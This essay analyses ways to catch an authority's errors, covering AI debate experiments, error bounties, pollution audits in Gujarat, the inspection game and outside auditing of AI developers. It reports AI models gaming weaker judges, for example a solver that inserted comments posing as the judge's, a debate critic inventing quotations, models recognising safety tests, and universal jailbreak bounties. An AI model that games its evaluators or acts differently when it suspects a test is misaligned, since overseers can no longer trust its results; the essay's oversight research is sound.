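A difference in preferences motivates an adviser less than a difference of opinion. An adviser who would want a bigger budget than the decision maker, whatever the facts were, does not expect evidence to bring the decision maker closer to him. If the evidence is public, he works no harder to find it than a like-minded adviser would. So in this model, a critic who accepts the authority's account of the facts and thinks it is wrong only about what is worth pursuing (a value error) has no extra reason to look for evidence.

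### Opposing an authority that is nearly always right

In the budget example, each advocate had a 30% chance of finding a case. If an authority is wrong 1% of the time and an opponent can demonstrate half of its errors, she has a case in only one decision in 200, so her reward for each case must be at least 200*K*. Paying by results gives a critic a reason to look for rare errors, but it doesn't make them cheaper to find, since a salaried critic costs the same per error found.

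The opponent's income would be very uneven. Someone who investigates 100 decisions has a 61% chance of finding nothing, and would have to investigate about 600 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Few individuals could live on such an uneven income, so the opposition would have to be an organisation large enough to spread the risk, or take part of its pay as salary. Paying a salary would mean offering a smaller prize, which would weaken the incentive to investigate.

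A large prize also encourages groundless objections. Suppose the opponent objects to all 1,000 of the authority's decisions, and the adjudicator wrongly upholds one groundless objection in 200. The opponent then wins about five cases on real errors and about five on groundless objections, so about half the reversals replace a right decision with a wrong one. Dewatripont and Tirole's model rules this out by assuming that advocates cannot forge evidence. A real institution would need a very accurate adjudicator or a charge for failed objections.

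The institution can save money by putting the searches in the right order. Beniers and colleagues point out that on a yes-or-no decision, a decision maker who leans towards the status quo should first ask for the case for change, and ask for the case against only if someone finds a case for change. When the authority is right 99% of the time, the opponent therefore investigates first. If she objects only when she has evidence, the authority's defenders need to investigate about five decisions per thousand.

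The two models also require different kinds of people. Che and Kartik's adviser must sincerely disagree, and such people may be scarce. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocate need only want the prize. Listeners may discount her opinions, as they do a devil's advocate's, but not an error she can demonstrate.

### AI debate

AI systems may make it affordable to have advocates argue both sides of every question. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. After a fixed number of turns, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Training does not reward honesty directly, so the proposal relies on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would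 make arguing for the truth the best way to win.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most experiments that answer is assigned, and it is wrong about half the time. An early test, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), asked people to judge questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false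 belief about the topic. The table gives the judges' accuracy, before and after the arguments where the researchers measured both.

| Experiment | Who argued | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

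In the two recent experiments, debate helped and a single adviser did not, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several judges' votes and weighting them by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing.

Rahman and colleagues' data also include 140 sessions in which a lone adviser argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one. In about half of them, the person gave up the right answer.

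### When persuasive debaters help

If training rewards winning, debaters will become more persuasive, so it matters whether persuasive debaters lead judges towards the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning. With a lone consultant, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, because selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones.

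In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described a weakness in the result for consultants, which was that the AI judge had believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge. More skilful debaters still made the judge more accurate, while more skilful consultants made no difference. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks and found that stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy only slightly.

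Much of the benefit seems to come from hearing evidence for both sides, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, and little from the exchange itself. Arnesen and colleagues had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge did about as well as with a debate, with roughly 77% accuracy. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

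The critic helped in three of the five model pairings Elasky and colleagues tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these two conditions make a critic useful, but an institution could test for both before relying on a debate. Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges were also uneven. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

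Presentation can sway people in a debate too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early framing that it kept returning to. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so unscreened tricks might work less well. But training a debater also selects for tricks that work, because the debater keeps using whatever wins.

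*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this process in an experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdict as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that posed as the judge's. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When the researchers added a critic that gained whatever reward the solver lost, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers.

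The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the solver lost, and it learned to nitpick. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every case by writing at length. It made up quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Kenton and colleagues think players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them, in this case with limits of up to 150 words. Such limits also leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

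None of these experiments involved an authority that is right 99% of the time. In most of them, the sides were assigned answers, one right and one wrong, and the solver in the mathematics experiment was right about three times in four. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict in 84% of debates, the best figure in the table, whether the authority is right or wrong. Over 1,000 decisions by an authority that is right 99% of the time, the judge would catch about 8 of the 10 errors but overturn about 158 of the 990 correct decisions. One verdict against the authority therefore raises the chance that it is wrong from 1% to only about 5%. Three such verdicts would make an error more likely than not if they were independent, but they probably wouldn't be if copies of one AI system did all the arguing.

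### Debates about values

No experiment has measured whether debate corrects mistaken value judgments. The COVID-19 claims were controversial but had factual answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on value judgments, where a judge may find it harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

The closest test is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. These questions had no answer key, so the study could not score the judge's accuracy, but it could show what influenced the verdicts. The judge, a weaker AI model, picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing. This suggests that its prior view settled most cases. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second. An institution that has its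 advocates search in sequence to save money should therefore still have them present their cases at the same time.

Debaters who were given a description of the judge and could choose a side tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favor, even when it contradicted the view they had given earlier. However, they were more persuasive when they argued for their earlier view. Carro and colleagues take this to support the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a governing AI with mistaken values would not be lying when it defended them. If the pattern holds for such a system, a copy of it that defends those values will argue more persuasively than a copy assigned to expose the mistake.

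## Bounties for demonstrated errors

An *error bounty* is a reward that anyone can collect by demonstrating a mistake. Bounty hunters don't have to be appointed or beat an opponent, and they gain nothing by arguing persuasively for an error they can't demonstrate. Software companies have long paid outsiders who find security flaws, and a few scientists now pay people who find errors in published research.

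### The break-even bounty

The bounty *B* has to make up for all the checks that find nothing. If a check costs *c*, including the checker's time, and earns the bounty with probability π*d*, she breaks even when π*dB* = *c*, or

*B* = *c*/(π*d*).

If the authority is wrong 1% of the time and a check finds half of its errors, as in the opposed advocate example, one check in 200 succeeds. If each check costs $1,000, the bounty must therefore be $200,000. If the authority improves until it is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the bounty must rise to $2 million because errors are rarer, even though each check is as easy as before.

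A flat fee of $1,000 per check would cost the funder the same $200,000 per error found, but it would make the funder, rather than the checker, bear the risk of a long run of checks that find nothing. A checker could also collect the fee without looking very hard. Still, a funder who pays fees knows how many checks she has bought, whereas one whose bounty goes unclaimed can't tell whether the authority made no mistakes or nobody looked.

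Bounty hunters can choose where to look, which makes some errors cheaper to find. Suppose that 100 of the authority's 1,000 decisions look doubtful, and that five of its ten errors are among them. The error rate in that group is 5%, so a bounty of $40,000 is enough to get those decisions checked. The other five errors are spread over 900 decisions that look safe, where the break-even bounty is $360,000, so a funder who offers $40,000 will leave half of the errors unfound.

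### Ten false claims for each true one

Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of checks on correct decisions lead to a mistaken claim of error. Then 1,000 checks produce about five true claims from the ten wrong decisions and about 50 false ones from the 990 correct decisions. The adjudicator has to examine about 11 claims for each real error it confirms. If the authority is wrong only 0.1% of the time, that number rises to about 100.

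When checks are expensive, adjudication is a small part of the total cost. If judging a claim also costs $1,000, adjudication adds $11,000 to the $200,000 bounty for each error. Suppose a new tool cuts the cost of a check to $10. The bounty can fall to $2,000, but adjudication still costs $11,000 per error, and cheap checks will also produce many more claims. The scarce resource is then the time of people who can tell a real error from a plausible one. Cutting the false-claim rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce their work from 11 claims per error to two. That would save $9,000 per error, while making checks even cheaper could save at most $2,000.

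A large bounty, like a large prize for an advocate, makes nearly hopeless claims worth submitting. If the bounty is $200,000, a claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worth $200 on average to someone who can produce it for a few cents. A deposit slightly above $200, lost if the claim fails, would remove the profit. It would hardly discourage an honest checker whose claim had a one-in-eleven chance, as in the example, since she could expect to gain about $18,000.

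### The ERROR project

The fullest attempt to bring bounties into science is ERROR, short for Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the project has 250,000 Swiss francs to spend between February 2024 and January 2028. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) describes its terms. The psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues choose highly cited papers, mainly in psychology, and pay a reviewer up to 1,000 francs to check each paper's code, statistics and citations. The reviewer also gets a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, which rises with the severity of the errors. The paper's authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

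ERROR combines a flat fee with a bounty, and its staff decide how severe an error is. The second payment to authors gives those who trust their work a reason to agree to a check. The team planned 100 reviews in four years, so it can spend an average of 2,500 francs per paper. A paper with the worst kind of error would cost up to 3,750 francs.

In the first review, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel that included a survey of earlier studies. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* (2024) reports that Poldrack looked at only 10% of the surveyed studies and found minor errors, none of which changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study. They found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same undetected error somewhere. Errors can therefore remain in a paper even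 when its author welcomes scrutiny, has the work rechecked, and the checking is simple.

*The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post by Elson on a statistics blog, reports that the project had published four reviews and completed 4% of those it planned, after using about a third of its time. One of the four had found a major error. ERROR's report on Hehman and colleagues concerns a 2018 paper that linked police killings of Black people to the implicit racial prejudice of white residents. The authors had tried to account for the size of the local Black population by subtracting one proportion from another, but this did not remove its influence. In a corrected model, the link with prejudice was no longer statistically significant, though a link with stereotypes about weapons remained. ERROR cannot order a correction, but it advised the authors to seek one from the journal.

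Other reviews have found smaller faults. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* lists slips such as 38 predictors where there should have been 40, and concludes that the paper's main findings stand. In *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, the reviewer repaired analysis code that no longer ran, and the original authors agreed to post a clean version, which is useful to later researchers even though no conclusion changed.

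One major error in four reviews is too little evidence to estimate an error rate. The true share of papers with major errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The sample is also self-selected, because ERROR needs the authors' consent and usually their data. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers and obtained consent for only 17. Authors who keep their data in order and are willing to let a stranger examine it may well make fewer errors than those who never reply.

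### What the money did not buy

Nature reported in 2024 that ERROR also found it hard to recruit reviewers who had the necessary technical skills and no conflict of interest with the authors. The base fee is roughly a week's pay for a postdoctoral researcher on the $58,000 a year that Wessel mentions. That may be fair for the hours, but a researcher's next job depends on publications, and a week spent checking someone else's work doesn't add any. Senior scientists already have a reputation, but they have little time for reviewing.

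A few hundred francs also does little to reduce resentment or the risks of exposing an error. The University of Bern's page describes error detection as work with "little to gain and much to lose" for both sides. According to Nature, the people with the right technical skills are often doctoral students and postdocs, who could harm their careers by exposing a mistake in the work of someone more established. An exposed error can also hurt the people who wrote the paper. Wessel deliberately offered a paper he had written alone, so that no former student without a permanent job would share the blame.

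*The case for a bug bounty in ML* proposes a similar scheme for machine-learning papers that would not need consent, because much of the field's code, data and trained models is already public and anyone can check a result without asking. The essay suggests rewards from about $5,000 for finding test questions that leaked into the training data to about $50,000 for finding fabricated baselines. Three senior researchers would judge each claim. A pilot with 100 papers would cost $3–5 million, at least ten times ERROR's whole budget. The essay describes retaliation against the checkers as the most worrying outcome. The scheme could also punish openness, because bounty hunters would concentrate on the papers that are easiest to check.

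A commenter on Elson's post worried that scientists could make mistakes on purpose and split the reward with a friend who reports them. ERROR doesn't let people nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson also replied that a few thousand francs is too little to justify hiding an error for years in the hope that the paper becomes famous enough for a review. This defence depends on the bounty being small. An authority that is nearly always right needs bounties of around $200,000, which would be more tempting to an official who could slip an error into one decision and share the money.

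### Software bounties and cheap checks

Software bounties have worked at far lower prices. In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company Sophos reports that it has paid $599,695 for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions, an average of about $447 per vulnerability. Curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026, or about $1,150 each, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. By the break-even formula, such prices can cover the cost of searching only where flaws are common or checking costs little. Some hunters may also accept less than their costs for the practice or the credit.

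A software flaw is also relatively easy to prove, since the reporter can supply a program that triggers it. Judging claims still takes a lot of work. Curl had a seven-person security team in September 2025, and Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report could take anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved more than one member.

In 2025, people used language models to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist, and curl's maintainers had to disprove each one. Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for "made up lies". By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the false reports had largely stopped, but better AI tools were producing more reports than ever.

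| Period | Reward | Volume of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Money | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Money | 3–4 a week by September | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | None | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Stenberg suspects that the money was a large part of what attracted the junk reports, but he notes that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had no similar surge in 2025. The AI tools also improved at about the time the rewards ended, so curl's experience can't separate the effect of ending the rewards from that of better tools. It does show that a bounty isn't always necessary. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg expected curl to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of the year before the end of June, after an average of about 13 a year under the bounty.

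The adjudicators' workload did not ease when the reports improved. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. A true report takes him longer than a false one because he also has to write a fix and a public warning. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026, the project received about ten reports a day for a while that month.

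The project had already tried several ways to discourage bad claims. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day under new names. He also shamed them publicly, which helped only somewhat. People often suggested an entry fee, a simple form of the deposit in the example above. Stenberg rejected it because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

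Since 26 October curl has instead required reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity, so most of the judging is now public. This spreads the adjudicator's work over many people, but it is safe only when publishing a claim does little harm, and it relies on volunteers who can read the code. On 1 October Google suspended most of its open-source bounty, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, because it was receiving more automated submissions and the vast majority were invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, also reports that Google plans to redesign the programme and has directed researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that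 rewards patches. Google had praised AI as a bug hunter for months before the suspension (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

Google had good reason for the praise, since curl had published no high-severity vulnerability since October 2023 when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found one in 2026. Another curl maintainer, Max Dymond, then enrolled the project in Anthropic's scanning service, which sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once in early November, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. By the middle of the month the maintainers had confirmed five and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's letter of 14 November 2026. The confirmed share was one in nine, close to the one in eleven in the worked example, and the claimant was a leading AI company with no bounty to gain.

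Cheap AI checks may also overlap. Stenberg notes that curl now gets very detailed duplicate reports, which suggests that different people's tools are finding the same flaws. Suppose two hunters check the same decision and only the first to report an error gets paid. If their chances of finding it are independent, the second hunter raises the detection rate from 50% to 75%, and they break even at a bounty of about $267,000. If they run the same model and find exactly the same errors, the detection rate stays at 50% and they need a bounty of $400,000 to break even. A funder could avoid this duplication by paying extra for errors that the common tools miss.

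### Awards for whistleblowers

Some governments pay far larger sums to people who expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it generally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those exceed $1 million. At a 15% share, a recovery of about $1.33 million would produce the $200,000 in the worked example.

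These awards mainly compensate insiders for risk. An employee who has seen the false invoices doesn't need to check 200 decisions to find one bad one, but reporting them could damage her career. Legal protection can reduce that risk, and a large award can offset it. The scheme also needs little budget, because the wrongdoer supplies the money. In December 2025, ERROR wrote on social media that it "cannot compete with million-dollar bounties for whistleblowers", but it welcomed the reward for such work in science.

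But the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered from people who knowingly cheat the government, so someone who finds an honest mistake in a scientific paper or a public policy gets nothing, however much harm the mistake does. Nor would it reward someone who showed that an authority had made a value error by sincerely pursuing the wrong goal.

### What AI developers pay for

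AI developers also run bounties, mostly for faults they can test directly. Google has a separate programme for vulnerabilities in its AI products. OpenAI opened a bounty in 2023 that paid $200 to $20,000 for security flaws. It excluded problems with the content of its models' output, on the grounds that these are not discrete bugs a developer can simply fix.

Developers later began to offer bounties for one way of making a model misbehave, the *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets the model to answer many kinds of dangerous question it should refuse. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for these in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got its model to answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers. Such claims are fairly easy to judge, because a reviewer can check whether the model answered the questions.

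A jailbreak bounty pays people to show that they can make a model break its developer's rules. Someone who believes that the rules themselves are wrong, or that following them leads the model to bad results, cannot submit that objection for a reward.

A funder could widen the terms, but the adjudicator would then have to settle claims on which reasonable people disagree. Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, faced a mild version of this problem when he offered rewards for errors in his own research. His *Bug Bounty Program* pays €400 for a coding error that changes a paper's main conclusion and a beer for a missing citation. He says the rewards depend on how objectively he can settle a claim as well as how serious the error is, because a small reward gives both sides less reason to argue. By that reasoning, a value error would earn very little, even if it were the most serious error an authority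 could make.

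## Auditors whose pay does not depend on the audited

An auditor, unlike a bounty hunter, earns her fee even if she finds nothing. But in most industries the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor. A company that dislikes one auditor's findings can hire a more lenient one next year, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to report good news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market without this conflict of interest. Their paper *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment on the effects of removing it.

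### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits of their air and water pollution. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

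The researchers and the regulator included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 to move to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

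Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. In back-checks, 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
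| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 81%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't be due to the new system attracting firms that were already more honest.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollutant concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits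 rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and they also risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

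### Which changes mattered

The experiment cannot show which change caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the others. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, and the comparison group had no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, though something else may have changed at the same time.

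Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason not to measure, even if a lottery assigned her to the plant.

More frequent inspections had less effect. In a report for one of their funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues give preliminary results from a second experiment on 961 plants. Government teams visited a random half of the plants 3.1 times a year on average and the other half 1.4 times. The regulator sent the first group more citations and closure warnings but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties.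 Pollution fell by a statistically insignificant 0.10 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that audit reform works better than extra inspections, but they suggest that finding more violations achieves little unless penalties follow.

Gujarat introduced a reformed audit system statewide in 2015. Plants again pay for their audits, but according to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random and the fee is fixed, so plants can no longer choose their auditor or bargain over the amount. Academic auditors recheck the work, according to 3ie, which funded the study.

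### The inspection game

Gujarat's auditors were checking plants that could profit from breaking the rules. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard form of the *inspection game*, which models this conflict. Suppose a violator gains *g* if nobody detects the violation and loses *f* if an auditor does. An inspection costs the auditor *c* and earns her *R* if there is a violation. In the basic model, an inspection never misses a violation.

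Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the auditor always inspected, nobody would break the rules and her inspections would be wasted effort. If she never inspected, everyone would break them. In equilibrium both sides therefore act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other side indifferent between its options. When the auditor inspects with probability *q*, a violation gains (1 − *q*)*g* − *qf* on average. This is zero when

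*q* = *g*/(*g* + *f*).

When the other side breaks the rules with probability *v*, an inspection earns *vR* − *c* on average, which is zero when

*v* = *c*/*R*.

If *g* is $10,000, *f* is $40,000, *c* is $1,000 and *R* is $10,000, auditors inspect 20% of the time and violations occur 10% of the time. Raising *f*, the cost of getting caught, to $90,000 halves the inspection rate to 10% but leaves the violation rate at 10%. Doubling *R*, the auditor's reward, leaves the inspection rate at 20% and halves the violation rate to 5%.

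The violation rate thus depends on the auditor's reward and not on the fine. A higher fine deters violators at first, but with fewer violations to catch, inspecting is no longer worth the auditors' effort, so they inspect less and violations return. A higher fine can reduce violations lastingly if the auditor receives a share of it, as some American whistleblowers do, because raising *f* then also raises *R*.

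Laboratory experiments support the prediction about rewards better than the one about fines. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, divided 196 people into inspectors and participants who could steal from one another. In theory, a higher penalty would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave the theft rate at 50%. In the experiment, inspections fell less than predicted, and theft also fell. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, then varied the inspectors' reward with 200 participants. Higher rewards reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspections, contrary to the theory.

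Ishikawa and Fontanari model players who copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating. With very few inspectors, the outcome depends on how common violations are at the start. If the starting rate is below *c*/*R*, inspecting loses money, all the inspectors stop, and violations spread through the whole population. A low initial violation rate is dangerous in this model because it drives out the inspectors who would notice violations increasing.

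### An authority that errs honestly

An authority that makes honest mistakes gains nothing from them, so the threat of an inspection does not lower its error rate π. An auditor paid only for the errors she finds won't check unless her expected reward, π*R*, is at least the cost of checking, *c*. With the figures above, she stops once the error rate falls below 10%. To keep her checking an authority that is wrong 1% of the time, the reward would have to rise to $100,000, assuming her checks never miss an error.

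When auditors stop checking a dishonest organisation, its violations increase until checking is worthwhile again. An honest authority's error rate doesn't rise when auditors stop checking, so they have no incentive to return, and the remaining errors go uncorrected. Someone therefore has to pay auditors to check, whether or not they find anything.

Back-checks can catch an auditor who takes the fee without looking, as they did in Gujarat, where false reports were common. In a sample of 200 readings, they would expose about 58 false reports at the old system's rate and about 11 at the new one's. They are much less useful when errors are rare. Suppose an authority is wrong 1% of the time, a careful check finds half of its errors, and a second auditor repeats 200 of the first auditor's reviews. If the first auditor approved everything unread, the second still has a 37% chance of finding no missed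 errors. If the first auditor was careful, the chance is 61%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of diligence, and an institution that wants better evidence may have to plant errors for its auditors to find.

Back-checks also need something that two auditors can measure separately and compare. Gujarat had legal limits and standard methods for measuring each pollutant. But two careful, honest auditors can disagree about whether an authority is pursuing the right goals.

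### Who audits AI developers

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models do much of their own checking. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists OpenAI's methods, which include fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and AI agents that look for misbehaviour. The company therefore chooses and pays for its auditors, and may have built the AI agents among them.

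The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. Because taxpayers fund it, its income does not depend on pleasing developers. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Public or charitable funding removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. An outsider can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access or the law requires it to. A developer that grants access voluntarily could give less of it to an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome report. That would give the evaluator a reason to be lenient, like an auditor who wants to be rehired.

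In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed a plan for regulation. Karpf points out that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's concern may be sincere, but his company would gain or lose a great deal from the rules he proposes. Amodei himself acknowledges in the essay that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

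Amodei's later proposals would give outsiders more power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress in early December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

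Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for their pay, and with the power to block training, they could act on their findings. An evaluator who works inside one company for years may still come to rely on its staff for information, or hope for a job there. The government could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators at random, moving them between companies regularly, and having a second team repeat a random share of their tests. In Gujarat, these back-checks cost about $180 per plant per year, roughly a fifth of the audit fee.

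### Models that recognise tests

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, while the back-checkers came unannounced. An AI model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use has, in effect, advance notice of every audit. In the inspection game, a violator with perfect notice would break the rules only when nobody was inspecting, so inspections would find nothing and neither the fine nor the auditor's reward would have any effect.

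AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for *alignment*, or whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognise a test.

The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Its importance also depends on how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so in 96% of ordinary cases too, the suspicion need not make the tests misleading, because the model would be just as cautious in ordinary use. If instead it suspects a test in only 20% of ordinary cases, and breaks a rule 1% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it does, the violation rate would be 0.04% in tests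 and 0.8% in ordinary use, twenty times as high. Evaluators would then need about 7,500 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, compared with about 300 if the model never suspected a test.

An honest error is less likely to disappear during a test, because a model that sees nothing wrong with its mistaken goal has no reason to act differently in front of an evaluator unless it expects the evaluator to disapprove. But the evaluator may see the behaviour clearly and still not recognise it as a mistake.

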